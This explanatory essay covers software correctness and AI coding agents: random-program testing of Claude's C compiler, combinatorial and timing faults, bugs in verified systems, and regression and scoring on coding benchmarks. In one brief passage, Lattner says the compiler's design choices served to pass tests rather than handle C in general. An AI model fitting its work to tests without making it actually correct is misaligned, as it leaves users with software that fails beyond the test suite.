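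Regehr ran YARPGen and Claude's compiler in a loop. Whenever he found a miscompilation, he used another tool to shrink the program, then gave it to OpenAI's coding agent Codex and asked it to fix the compiler and add a test for the fault. After 11 repairs, he left YARPGen running overnight, and about 200,000 programs produced no miscompilation. He then ran about 200,000 Csmith programs through the repaired compiler and again found none.

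He had found all 11 faults without Csmith, so repairs prompted by another tool had apparently removed the cause of the Csmith failures. A high failure rate can come from a few faults. Livinskii and colleagues observed that one compiler fault may affect 1% of random programs, another 0.01% and another 0.0001%, so fixing the most common faults removes most of the failures. Judging by Codex's summaries of the repairs, ten of the 11 faults concerned the size or sign of whole numbers. The other was a shortcut that could make a decision depend on the wrong value.

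Later that month, Regehr (2026) wrote in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* that the compiler had 34 serious miscompilation bugs "within easy reach". He doesn't explain the difference between 34 and 11. The 11 is better documented because his first post links to each repair. Both are counts of faults, while the 14 and 5 in the GitHub report are counts of failing programs.

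### Why the test suites missed these faults

The agents had an oracle, since Carlini's test system already used GCC as a reference for the kernel, but they lacked inputs that would reach the faulty code. Regehr argues that the compiler would not have had these bugs if the agents had used Csmith and YARPGen while they worked.

Part of the explanation is how the agents used their tests. When an agent repairs whatever faults a fixed suite reveals, the remaining faults are mostly in behavior the suite doesn't test, so the suite becomes less informative with each repair even as the pass rate rises. A 99% pass rate after two weeks of such repairs is much weaker evidence about programs outside the suite than the same score from a compiler whose developers had never seen the suite. A random generator has less of this weakness because it supplies new programs every night.

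People also tend to write typical code. Yang and colleagues attribute much of Csmith's success to its unusual combinations of language features, which fixed test suites rarely contain. Even a careful tester can easily miss a whole region. The hand-written checks in *Evaluating Claude’s C Compiler Against GCC* cover ten areas, including function pointers and floating-point arithmetic, but none of the programs declares an unsigned variable. Half of all 32-bit unsigned values are too large for the signed format, but ordinary programs seldom use them.

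Running more of the compiler's code would not necessarily have helped. Yang and colleagues found that GCC's own test suite ran 75.13% of the compiler's lines, and that adding 10,000 Csmith programs raised this only to 75.58%, even though Csmith was finding faults that the suite had missed. Their best guess is that counting lines is too crude a measure. The same code widens 3,000 and 3,357,492,005, even when a fault in it affects only the second.

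There is evidence that some of the bugs Csmith finds in established compilers matter, even though nobody writes programs like the ones it generates. GCC's developers gave 25 of these bugs their highest priority, which blocks a new release until someone fixes the bug. At least eight times, programmers working on real applications ran into a bug that Csmith had already found. No such evidence exists for Claude's compiler.

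### What random programs miss

Random generators also leave some kinds of program untested. In 2011, Csmith produced no text strings, floating-point numbers or recursive functions. It is also designed to produce only valid programs, so it would never have revealed that Claude's compiler accepts "hello" as a whole number, a bug that six hand-written programs were enough to expose.

Livinskii and colleagues found that every generator of test programs eventually stops finding new bugs in a given compiler, even though bugs remain. Csmith had apparently reached that point with the major open-source compilers GCC and LLVM. YARPGen then found 83 new bugs in GCC, 62 in LLVM and 76 in Intel's compiler. Its first version had only experimental support for loops. *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages*, by Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, describes a later version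 that targets loops and found another 122 bugs in several compilers.

New code also introduces new bugs. RISE, an industry group that develops software for RISC-V processors, continuously tests GCC with random programs generated by Csmith and YARPGen, and still finds bugs that GCC's own test suite misses.

### Was the compiler's design sound?

Before Regehr's tests, Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, read the source code of Claude's compiler. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) compared it to a competent textbook implementation by a strong team of undergraduates. But he thought several design choices served to pass tests rather than handle C in general, and he predicted that the compiler would not generalise well beyond its test suite.

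Regehr had considered a similar possibility, that the agents might have fitted the compiler so closely to its tests that no series of small repairs would make it work on other programs. He had half expected Codex's patches to be clumsy and make the code more chaotic, but after 11 local repairs the random tests stopped finding faults. Codex went badly wrong only once, when Regehr gave it a shrunken program with no defined result, and he noticed and discarded that change.

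This is good evidence that the design could support correct translation, at least for the part of C that the two tools generate, but it doesn't settle Lattner's wider doubt. The repairs didn't add the missing checks for invalid programs, and Regehr is sure that more faults remain in the parts of C that the tools don't cover. He also chose not to read Codex's changes closely, so he can't say whether they are good beyond seeming to work.

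He says most of the 11 faults are the kind a person would make by writing a C compiler without reading the standard carefully. Established compilers tend to fail in more obscure places. Of the 79 bugs that Csmith had found in GCC by 2011, at least 49 were in the part that optimises the source code, and none was known to be in the part that interprets it.

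## Why do components that work alone fail together?

An interaction fault appears only when two or more components, options or conditions are combined, each of which may be ordinary on its own. It differs from an edge case, which can be a single unusual value, such as a room that nobody booked.

Suppose the office adds two options to its booking page. Automatic release cancels a booking if nobody checks in within 15 minutes, so that other staff can use the room. Weekly booking lets a team reserve the same hour every week, and the page stores the whole series as one booking. Each option works when tested alone, but when both are on, one missed meeting cancels the whole series and the team loses its room for the rest of the year.

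### Ten options, 1,024 configurations

A page with ten on/off options has 2^10, or 1,024, configurations. Every further option doubles the number, so 34 options allow about 17 billion.

A tester who checks only pairs of options has much less to cover. Ten on/off options form 45 pairs, and each pair has four settings (both off, both on, only the first on, or only the second on), for a total of 180. In general, n options with v values each have C(n, t) × v^t settings of t options at a time, where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the n options. Ten on/off options therefore have 960 three-way settings and 3,360 four-way settings.

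Each test sets all ten options at once, so it covers one setting of every pair. A few well-chosen tests can therefore cover all 180. Testers call such a set a covering array. This one has six tests for the options A to J:

| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off | off | off | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | on | on | on | on | on | on | off | off | off | off |
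| 3 | on | on | on | off | off | off | on | on | on | off |
| 4 | on | off | off | on | on | off | on | on | off | on |
| 5 | off | on | off | on | off | on | on | off | on | on |
| 6 | off | off | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | on |

Building it takes two steps:

1. Turn every option off in test 1. This covers "both off" for every pair.
2. Turn each option on in exactly three of the other five tests, and use a different three for each option. There are ten ways to choose three tests out of five, which is just enough for ten options.

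Each option is on in three of the five tests, and no two options have the same three. Any two options are both on in at least one test, because two sets of three can't fit into five tests without overlapping. Each is also on in at least one test without the other, because the two sets differ.

An eleventh option would require a seventh test, but seven tests are enough for up to 15 options. Combinations of four options are harder to cover. Each test covers 210 four-way settings, so six tests cover at most 1,260 of the 3,360 possible, or 37.5%. If a fault requires specific settings of four options, these six tests will probably miss it.

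*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, shows an array that covers all 960 three-way settings of ten options in 13 tests. The guide also gives the number of tests in such arrays as proportional to v^t × log n, where v is the number of values per option, t is the number of options in each combination, and n is the total number of options. Adding options therefore adds few tests, while adding values per option or covering larger combinations adds many.

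### How many conditions a failure needs

Whether testing pairs is enough depends on how many conditions it takes to trigger real faults. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) investigated this in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*. For example, they count two conditions if a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes.

They analysed 329 error reports from the development and integration testing of a NASA system that collects and stores scientific data. They then compared the results with earlier counts for recalled medical devices and for early releases of the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. The table, with percentages from the NIST guide, gives the share of failures that needed no more than a certain number of conditions:

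| Conditions | Medical devices | Mozilla browser | Apache server | NASA system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% |
| 2 or fewer | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% |
| 3 or fewer | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 or fewer | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| 5 or fewer | | 99% | 96% | |
| 6 or fewer | | 100% | 100% | |

Testing every pair would have guaranteed triggering 97% of the medical device failures but only 70% of the server failures, though it might have triggered some of the others by chance. Kuhn and colleagues also cite a study of the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, in which testing all pairs found more than 80% of the faults in the plans but only about half of those in the planning engine and the interfaces.

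According to the NIST guide, pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of a system's bugs, or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering all four-way to six-way combinations, but notes that even this may not find every defect. The extra coverage requires many more tests. For a device with 20 inputs and ten possible values each, the 2004 study mentions a tool that covers all pairs in 180 tests. Covering every four-way combination might take 20,000 tests, and covering every possible combination of inputs would take 10^20.

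A few conditions are usually enough to cause a failure, possibly because programs seldom check many things at once. The NIST guide reports that of 7,685 conditional statements in aircraft software, 74% depended on one variable and 94% on no more than two. Faulty code behind two checks runs only when both conditions are true. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives the example of a failure that occurred only when the altitude adjustment was 0 metres and the flow was below 2.2 litres a minute.

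The percentages describe failures that somebody noticed and understood. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls came with enough information to count the conditions. A fault that needs eight conditions rarely occurs and is hard to reproduce, so it is less likely to be counted. The browser and server counts may instead be too high, because some reports were vague and the researchers may have counted irrelevant conditions.

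Infrequent failures can still be serious. On the USS Yorktown, a zero in one database field caused a division by zero that crashed the local network and disabled the whole ship.

### Two features and no agreed answer

A covering array supplies inputs, but somebody still has to decide what the software should do with each one. The decision is easy for automatic release and weekly bookings, because nobody wants one missed meeting to cancel a year of meetings. But engineers working on telephone networks kept finding pairs of features for which no one had decided the right behaviour, and they called this the feature interaction problem.

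Call forwarding sends calls for one number to another number. Call screening rejects calls from any number on a list that the customer has drawn up. Suppose Alice has put Carl's number on her list, and Bob has forwarded his phone to Alice's. When Carl calls Bob, the network can do one of two things:

- It can compare Alice's list with Bob's number, because the call reached her from Bob's phone. Her phone rings, and she finds herself talking to someone she had blocked.
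- It can compare the list with Carl's number, because he made the call. Carl is turned away, although he called Bob, who never blocked him.

Either way, both features meet their own specifications. The specification for call screening requires rejecting calls from the listed numbers. It didn't need to define "from" when calls involved only two phones. The better choice depends on whether Alice is avoiding Carl or covering for Bob at work, and the network has no information about that.

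If testers turn on both features and make this call, they will see that the features conflict, but they will have no expected result to compare with. The specification doesn't give one either, so more testing can't fill the gap. The number of pairs of features also grows much faster than the number of features. Ten features have 45 pairs, and a hundred have 4,950. Most pairs won't conflict, but someone has to check them to know that.

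The booking page could have the same problem. Suppose one feature offers a cancelled slot to the first team on a waiting list, and another lets a team hand its booking to another team. Sales gives its slot to Legal while Marketing is first on the list. Marketing should get the room if handing over a booking counts as cancelling it, and Legal should get it otherwise, but neither feature's specification covers this case.

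### Faults that depend on timing

A feature can also interact with itself when two people use it at once. The booking page first checks that the room is free and then saves the booking. The saved bookings are shared state, meaning data that several running parts of a program can read and change.

Suppose Anna and Ben both request Room 4 for 10:00. Each request checks whether the room is free and then saves the booking, so the four steps can happen in six orders. In two of these orders, one request finishes before the other starts, and the page correctly refuses the later one. In the other four, both checks come before either save, so both checks show the room as free and the page saves both bookings.

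A test suite that sends one request at a time tries only the two safe orders. Ten simultaneous requests have about 2.4 × 10^15 possible orders. A tester usually can't choose which one occurs, because the order depends on the network, the processor and whatever else the computer is doing.

Running the same test again may not show the fault either. Suppose 5 milliseconds pass between the check and the save, and the two requests arrive at random moments within the same second. They will collide about 1% of the time, so a developer who repeats the test 100 times still has a 37% chance of missing the fault. Adding code to record each step may change the timing enough to make the fault disappear. Programmers call a fault like this a Heisenbug, after the physicist Werner Heisenberg. The usual fix is to make the check and the save a single step that no other request can interrupt.

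Kuhn and colleagues mention a failure of this kind on the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, where a complex series of events led to a priority inversion. In a priority inversion, an urgent task waits for something that a less urgent task is using, while other tasks keep the less urgent one from finishing. Kuhn and colleagues accept that covering arrays may work less well for software that depends on the order of events. An array ensures that certain settings occur together, but it doesn't control which event comes first.

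They also discuss the idea that most bugs in released products are Heisenbugs, because testing has already removed the easy ones. Their data didn't clearly support it, but a failure that nobody can repeat probably rarely leads to a report detailed enough for a study like theirs.

### Bugs around proven code

Distributed systems have many problems of this sort. They run on several computers, which keep copies of the same data and update each other over a network. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. The systems' developers had formally verified them, meaning a computer had checked a mathematical proof that the code meets a formal specification.

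Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the project and specifically looked for mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the computers agree on the data. They found none. They did find 16 bugs elsewhere:

- Eleven were in the shim layer, the mostly unverified code that connects the proven part to the network, the disk and the operating system.
- Three were in the tools that the developers used to check or build the systems.
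- Two were in the specifications.

In most cases, one part relied on an assumption that another part didn't satisfy. Chapar's method for keeping copies of its data consistent assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates in a way that let the network lose or duplicate them. An old update that arrived a second time could overwrite a newer value.

Verdi had three bugs that appeared when a server fell behind the others. If a server was offline while the rest handled about 200 requests, the list of what it had missed was too big for the memory set aside to receive it, and the returning server crashed. At about 2,500 missed requests, the list was too big to send, and the server trying to send it stopped responding to its users. After fixing both problems, Fonseca and colleagues found that a lag of more than 500,000 requests made the sending server run out of stack memory and crash.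 The code that crashed came from the verified part of the program, but the proof didn't cover memory use. A short test in which every server stays online would not have revealed any of these bugs.

Two of the tool bugs did more harm together than they would have separately. IronFleet came with incompatible libraries, which crashed the program that checks proofs. Another tool was supposed to detect such crashes, but it read only the first message and missed the one that reported the problem. As a result, the system approved every program, including those with deliberately false claims.

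One of the specification bugs is disputed. IronFleet's specification didn't require a repeated request to take effect only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the protection against duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they did not consider this a bug because their definition of correctness had never included the property. Other software that relies on IronFleet could still give wrong results if its programmers expected the protection.

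These were three research prototypes, so the exact split between the categories may not hold for other systems. For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, which suggests that the proofs had prevented a kind of mistake that occurs in practice. Only 24 came from a program running several threads at once, although they note that people often under-report such bugs.

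### Linux files that failed in pairs

Some of the Linux kernel bugs in Claude's C compiler were also interaction faults. These bugs appeared only when Claude's compiler handled both files in a particular pair, and not when GCC compiled one of them. Carlini used delta debugging to find these pairs.

Suppose there are eight files, and the kernel fails only if Claude's compiler handles both file 2 and file 7. Delta debugging could find the pair like this:

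1. Give files 1 to 4 to Claude's compiler and the rest to GCC, then do the reverse. The kernel works both times, so a search that simply keeps the failing half has nothing to go on.
2. Give all eight files to Claude's compiler again, but move small groups to GCC. The kernel still fails without files 3 and 4, so they don't matter. Nor do files 5 and 6.
3. Move the remaining files to GCC one at a time. The kernel still fails without file 1 and without file 8, but works without file 2 or file 7. Those two are the pair.

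The method saves a lot of work in a large program, since 1,000 files form 499,500 pairs. Carlini doesn't explain what was wrong with the pairs he found. A pair can fail if each file uses a little too much memory but only the two together exceed the limit.

### New code that breaks old code

Every change to a program combines new code with old code and may cause a regression, in which something that used to work stops working. Carlini set up a system to test each change to Claude's compiler and block those that broke something, but regressions remained frequent.

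*TensorBench* (2026) measured how often coding agents cause regressions in a set of tasks on a framework for numerical computing. Claude 4.7 broke at least one existing test in 16.1% of its changes, compared with 36.7% for Codex 5.4. A model can get better at adding features without getting better at preserving existing ones. Codex 5.4 solved more tasks than its predecessor, Codex 5.3, but it also broke existing tests more often, up from 28.1% of changes.

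*TDAD* (2026) counts broken tests instead of changes. On repair tasks from real software projects, an agent broke 6.08% of the tests that had passed before. With a tool that maps which tests a change might affect, this fell to 1.82%, although the agent also solved slightly fewer tasks. A few very damaging changes can dominate such a figure. Without the tool, three changes broke every test that had previously passed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses the term "regression tax" for the extra work of dealing with new failures as well as the original bug.

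The damage adds up when an agent keeps working on the same program. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tests ten models on 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent starts a fresh conversation for each request and works on the code left by the previous one. After each request, hidden tests check both the new behaviour and everything the agent should have preserved.

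Claude Opus 5.5 broke a passing test at least once in 22.9% of its attempts at a chain of requests, the lowest rate of the ten models. Kimi K3 had the highest, at 42.8%. If the risk were the same at every request, these rates would mean about 1.3% and 2.8% per request, which a benchmark of single requests could easily miss. The original developers' code passes all the hidden tests at every step, so it was possible to complete the chains without breaking anything.

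The agents mostly broke their own earlier work. Cuadron and Gupta used AI models to sort the failures by cause, so the categories are approximate. Of the 1,251 cases in which a previously passing test failed, 1,111 involved tests from an earlier request in the same chain. In one case, GPT-5.6 had to change a feature it had added at request 8. It saw from the project's history that the feature was new and concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve. It then redesigned the feature, and two tests from request 8 failed.

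Letting the agent repair its failures had the same side effect. In another experiment, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent whenever a request had failed, without saying why, and gave it one chance to fix the problem. The share of chains that ended with every test passing rose by 1 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model, but the share in which the agent broke a passing test along the way also rose, by 3 to 9 points.

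## How far is mostly working software from fully correct software?

A program with a few edge-case or interaction faults usually still passes most of its tests. One common score, the test pass rate, is the share of tests the program passes, so it gives partial credit. Another, all-or-nothing scoring, counts the task as fully resolved only if the program passes every grading test. Several benchmarks report both, and the two scores differ widely.

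### Three scores for the same code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems split into 196 stages, called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new piece of the specification and has to extend the program it has written so far. In one problem, the agent builds a code search tool that starts with simple searches of Python files, and later checkpoints add other languages, searches by code structure and automatic fixes. The agent sees the specification and its examples but never the tests.

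The tests fall into four groups:

- Core tests check behaviour that the specification mentions or shows in an example.
- Functionality tests are hidden tests that check the rest of the behaviour thoroughly.
- Error tests check how the program handles failures.
- Regression tests are all the tests from earlier checkpoints.

Each checkpoint gets three all-or-nothing grades, which require passing different groups of tests. The results below are for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, from the public leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page.

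| Score | What the program must pass | Checkpoints solved |
|---|---|---|
| Core | The core tests | 69.4% (136 of 196) |
| Isolated | All tests for the current checkpoint | 31.6% (62 of 196) |
| Strict | Those tests and all tests from earlier checkpoints | 16.3% (32 of 196) |

The program passed the core tests at 136 checkpoints. At 74 of these, it failed at least one error or functionality test for the same checkpoint. At another 30, it passed every new test but failed an older one.

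The strict score can count one mistake many times. Suppose an agent works through five checkpoints and gets everything right except one error case at the second, which it never fixes. Its core score is 100% and its isolated score is 80%, but its strict score is 20% because the same test fails again at every later checkpoint. Orlanski and colleagues report the isolated score to separate these carried-over failures from faults in the new work.

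The relative gap between the core score and the isolated score also widened as the programs grew. Across the 15 models in the paper, the core score fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last. It was 2.5 times the isolated score at the start and 5.4 times at the end, which implies that the isolated score fell from about 26% to under 7%. No model solved every checkpoint of any problem.

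GPT-5.5 had the best strict score in the paper, at 14.8%, or 29 checkpoints. GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest strict score on the leaderboard, solved only three more. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the leaderboard on the core score (74.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol on the isolated score (32.1%). Some of these leads are tiny, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's one-checkpoint lead over GPT-6 Astra on the isolated score.

### Failing by one test in 388

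Agents get much closer to full marks on the tasks in *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which were developed from 17 open-source projects. The agent receives a document describing the required behaviour, a description of the program's public interface and an empty folder, and has two hours to build the whole project. A task counts as solved only if the submission passes every hidden test.

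A perfect score is possible on every task, because the developers checked before release that a reference program passed the full test suite. They also checked that versions of the program with deliberate faults did not pass.

They tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. With one run per task, that made 306 runs, of which 134 passed every test. Another 51 never got a complete set of results, mostly because the agent ran out of time or stopped without submitting anything. The remaining 121 failed at least one test:

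| Hidden tests passed | Runs |
|---|---|
| 99% or more | 23 |
| 95% to 99% | 57 |
| 90% to 95% | 15 |
| 50% to 90% | 23 |
| Less than 50% | 3 |

In 95 of the 121 failures, the software passed at least 90% of the hidden tests. GPT-6 Astra, in OpenAI's Codex harness, solved 15 of the 17 tasks. On the other two, it passed 505 of 507 tests and 308 of 320. Claude Opus 5.5, in the OpenCode harness, failed one task by a single test, passing 387 of 388.

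In OpenCode, GPT-6 Astra solved only 12 tasks. Its average test pass rate was almost the same in both harnesses, at 99.8% with Codex and 99.7% with OpenCode. With a single run per task, some of the difference in solved tasks may be due to chance. When a model passes nearly every test, a few failures can determine whether several tasks count as solved.

The first 11 tasks come from well-known projects whose code the models have probably seen, so the scores may be higher than they would be on unfamiliar software. Yang, Shi and colleagues have not yet traced the failed tests to their causes. Three runs on a task to read and write YAML, a format for configuration files, each passed 505 of 507 tests. All three may have failed tests because of the same rule, but the published percentages don't show which tests failed.

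### Two hundred programs to rebuild

In the much larger *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), agents must rebuild 200 existing programs, from small utilities to FFmpeg, SQLite and the PHP interpreter. As in MirrorCode, they can run the original program but can't read its code or use the internet. They don't get the example tests that MirrorCode provides.

Few of the original projects had suitable tests, so the developers had another agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, produce them:

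1. The agent reads the original's source code, documentation and existing tests. It then writes tests of behaviour that a user could observe, such as printed text or new files.
2. It measures which lines of the original program the tests run, and writes more tests for the lines they miss.
3. An automatic check flags weak tests, such as one that only checks that the program exits without an error. The agent rewrites them.
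4. The developers discard any test that the original doesn't pass every time, and any test that a dummy program passes.

This produced a median of 770 tests per program, with a range from 224 to 14,645. In a sample of 100 projects, the tests ran an average of 79.7% of the original's lines.

When the paper came out on 6 May 2026, none of the nine models had fully resolved any task. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on six of the 200 programs (3%). On 12 May, Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's developers, announced that GPT-5.5 had solved the first task at two effort settings, using C at one and Python at the other. The launch results predate models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

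Most of the launch attempts fell far short of passing every test. The median run passed 32% of its tests, and fewer than 5% of runs passed more than 90%. Results also depended heavily on program size. Yang, Lieret and colleagues divided the programs into three groups by the amount of code and the number of outside libraries they used. Claude Opus 4.7 passed an average of 73.8% of the tests in the easiest group and 25.0% in the hardest.

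### What 99% per test amounts to

Suppose a program has a chance p of passing each test, and the result of one test tells us nothing about the others. Its chance of passing all n tests is then

P = pⁿ

For a program that passes each test with 99% probability, the chance of passing all 770 is 0.99^770, or about 0.04%. Small improvements in p make an enormous difference:

| Chance of passing each test | Chance of passing all 224 | Chance of passing all 770 |
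|---|---|---|
| 99% | 11% | 0.04% |
| 99.9% | 80% | 46% |
| 99.99% | 98% | 93% |

Increasing the chance of passing each test from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the expected pass rate, but it raises the chance of passing all 770 tests from almost nothing to nearly one half.

Real test results are not independent, because many tests depend on the same code. If a program can't read its configuration file, every test that uses one will fail. Suppose the 770 tests cover 77 features with ten tests each, and the ten tests for a feature always pass or fail together. If the program has a 99% chance of getting each feature right, its expected test pass rate is still 99%, but its chance of a perfect score is 0.99^77, or 46%, about a thousand times higher than with independent tests. The 0.04% figure is therefore a poor prediction for any real program, though it shows why passing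 every test in a long suite requires far more than 99% reliability.

A small mistake can also make many tests fail at once and produce a very low score. On one ProgramBench task, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 2.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.5%. One reader concluded that something in the evaluation must be broken. That is possible, but a nearly complete program that crashes on start-up would get a score similar to Opus 4.7's.

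The number of failed tests also doesn't indicate how much the failures matter. The best MirrorCode versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. According to Epoch AI, the test they failed covered an edge case in a rarely used command for changing date annotations. Epoch AI calls these versions near-perfect but accepts that they don't strictly solve the task.

If the office's booking page passed 769 of 770 tests, its test pass rate would be 99.87%. The one failure might be a wrongly formatted date on the monthly report, which somebody could fix later. But if the page failed the test that requests Room 4 twice for the same hour, the office couldn't use it. Yang, Lieret and colleagues write that a single failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw, so they use the test pass rate only to compare models.

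### The dispute over ProgramBench's tests

*Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the tests may be at fault when no model gets a perfect score. The agent that writes the tests can read the original program's source code, but the agent that rebuilds the program can't, so the tests may require behaviour that nobody would find by running the program. The post's extreme example is a program with a backdoor, which behaves normally until someone types one particular string.

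The post's real example is seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. According to the post, the tests use two seqtk commands that are missing from the documentation given to the rebuilding agent. One finds runs of a repeated letter, and the other counts short sequences. The post also claims that the agent that wrote the tests knew these commands were undocumented.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues anticipated the objection and argue that the original program is the complete specification, because an agent can run the same command as any test to find out what the test expects. In their view, obscure behaviour makes a task harder but not unfair, as long as the documentation or the program's help text mentions the feature.

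They also audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented option or command. In five tasks, they thought the expected output might depend on details such as how the original rounds numbers, but they read those tests and found none that checked such details.

The audit and the post contradict each other about seqtk, unless they differ on what counts as documentation. If the post is right, the audit missed at least one case. One example among 200 tasks is little evidence of how common the problem is, but under all-or-nothing scoring, even rare unfair tests could affect many tasks. If one test in a thousand were unfair, and these were scattered at random, 54% of tasks with 770 tests would contain at least one. An undocumented command probably leads to several unfair tests for the same program, so fewer tasks would be affected.

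Unfair tests could therefore explain why there were no perfect scores at launch. They are a much less convincing explanation for the median test pass rate of 32%, because that would require most of the tests in a typical task to be unfair.

A reader of the post was also concerned that in one task, 79 tests, about a tenth of the total, were labeled as ignored because the original program failed them. This suggests that the agent writing the tests often got the expected output wrong. But the fourth step is meant to discard such tests, and an ignored test can't cause a false fail.

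Yang, Lieret and colleagues did not formally study how well people would do, but they guess that an average task could take a person or team days, weeks or even months. A programmer who had tried MirrorCode tasks by hand wrote that they didn't think they had ever reached 100%, even with a tool that generated random inputs to find edge cases. Some of the original programs had bugs that a faithful copy had to reproduce. An agent that falls short of a perfect score is therefore not necessarily worse than a good engineer.

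### Too little money, or too little feedback?

Low spending might also explain the launch results. Epoch AI criticizes many benchmarks for limiting an attempt to around $1 to $10, even when a person would need weeks for the task. It doesn't name ProgramBench, but the launch runs were cheap compared with MirrorCode's. They cost an average of $3.81 per task for Claude Opus 4.7 and $0.33 for GPT-5.4, while rebuilding gotree in MirrorCode cost $251.

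ProgramBench, however, had no spending limit. An agent could take up to 1,000 steps and six hours, and in 98.1% of runs it submitted its program before reaching either limit. GPT-5.4 averaged only 16 model calls per run. For most models, a larger allowance would have made no difference unless something also made the agent keep working. Claude Opus 4.6 was a partial exception, since it ran out of time on 29 of the 200 tasks.

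The ProgramBench agents probably stopped early partly because they had no tests to run. A MirrorCode agent can see from its score on the example tests that it has more to do, but a ProgramBench agent has to think of commands to try, compare the two programs itself and decide when it has tried enough. This fits Greenblatt's impression that agents do far better when they can check their own work.

In the ProgramBench data, the cost of a run is also only weakly correlated with its test pass rate (0.21), mostly because stronger models tend to spend more. Nearly all these runs were cheap, so the correlation is little evidence of what an agent could do with $250.

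The two teams also chose their programs differently. Someone from the MirrorCode team replied to the LessWrong post that AI could solve most of their tasks, and that they had made more effort to ensure the tasks were fair and possible. MirrorCode's developers checked by hand whether an engineer could reasonably rebuild each program. Yang, Lieret and colleagues decided against checking by hand because they found it too slow for a large benchmark and too subjective. For example, whether the eighth decimal place of a result matters depends on whether someone is using it to steer a satellite.

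MirrorCode and ProgramBench differ in their choice of programs, in the feedback they give agents and in how much the agents spent, so their overall scores can't show how much each difference contributed. Running the same agents on ProgramBench with some of the tests visible would test more directly whether limited feedback was the main obstacle.

### What partial and all-or-nothing scores measure

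A test pass rate is the share of a particular set of tests that a program passes, so it depends heavily on how those tests were written. When Yang, Lieret and colleagues added the automatic check for weak tests, four models' scores fell by 20 to 30 percentage points, but their ranking didn't change. A pass rate of 80% therefore doesn't mean that 80% of the program works. Pass rates are more useful for comparing programs on the same tests, or for tracking progress on tasks that nobody can yet finish.

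The test pass rate also gives a feature with 100 tests a hundred times the weight of a feature with one, regardless of which matters more to users. The LessWrong post suggests giving an important test 100 points and a test of a rarely used feature one point. Someone would then have to decide which features matter, and two offices with different needs might weight the same tests differently.

All-or-nothing scoring measures whether a program has any fault that the test suite can detect. That is closer to what people need from a compiler or a payment system, where one undetected fault can do a lot of damage. But the result depends on the size of the suite, since a program that passes all of 224 tests might fail some of 14,645. All-or-nothing scoring is also very sensitive to false fails. One unfair test in a suite of 770 lowers a program's test pass rate by at most 0.13 percentage points, but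 it can reduce a correct program's all-or-nothing score to zero.

Ranking models by average test pass rate can give a different order from ranking them by how many of their programs pass nearly all tests. At ProgramBench's launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had a higher average pass rate than Claude Opus 4.7 (52.0% versus 51.2%), but Opus 4.7 had more programs that passed at least 95% of their tests.

A score of zero also gives developers little help in improving an agent. In Zero2Repo, a program that passes 387 of 388 tests gets the same score as a run that submits nothing. The first agent needs to check its work against the specification more carefully, while the second needs to finish on time. Yang, Shi and colleagues therefore record both the score and how each run ended, and suggest that developers who train agents on such tasks treat the two failures differently.

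## Why do task descriptions leave requirements out?

An agent working on MirrorCode or ProgramBench can answer most of its questions by running the original program. New software usually has no original, so its developer has to work from a description, and no description covers everything the client needs. Some requirements are missing because they seemed too obvious to mention, some because the client knew them but didn't think they were relevant, and some because nobody knew them yet.

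### Three kinds of unwritten requirement

The office didn't write down that bookings must survive a server restart, or that one member of staff must not be able to log in as another, probably because both requirements seemed too obvious to mention. Everyone in software would assume them, and an experienced programmer will provide for both without being told.

Other requirements depend on facts about the place where the software will be used. Suppose Rooms 7 and 8 are two halves of one hall, separated by a folding wall. Someone books Room 7 for a 60-person training course, planning to open the wall, and Sales books Room 8 for the same afternoon. The page accepts both bookings because they are for different rooms. Everyone in the building knows about the wall, but the task description doesn't mention it because nobody thought it had anything to do with software. A programmer in another city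 wouldn't know about it.

People also discover things they want when they see a working version. After a week of seeing that a room is booked, the staff realise they want to know who booked it, so they can ask to swap. The office couldn't have put this in the description because nobody had wanted it yet.

These gaps need different remedies. An experienced developer would know to make bookings survive a restart. To learn about the folding wall, the developer would have to ask or visit the building. The staff only realized they wanted to see names after using the page, so asking them beforehand would not have helped.

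### Software can meet its specification and still fail

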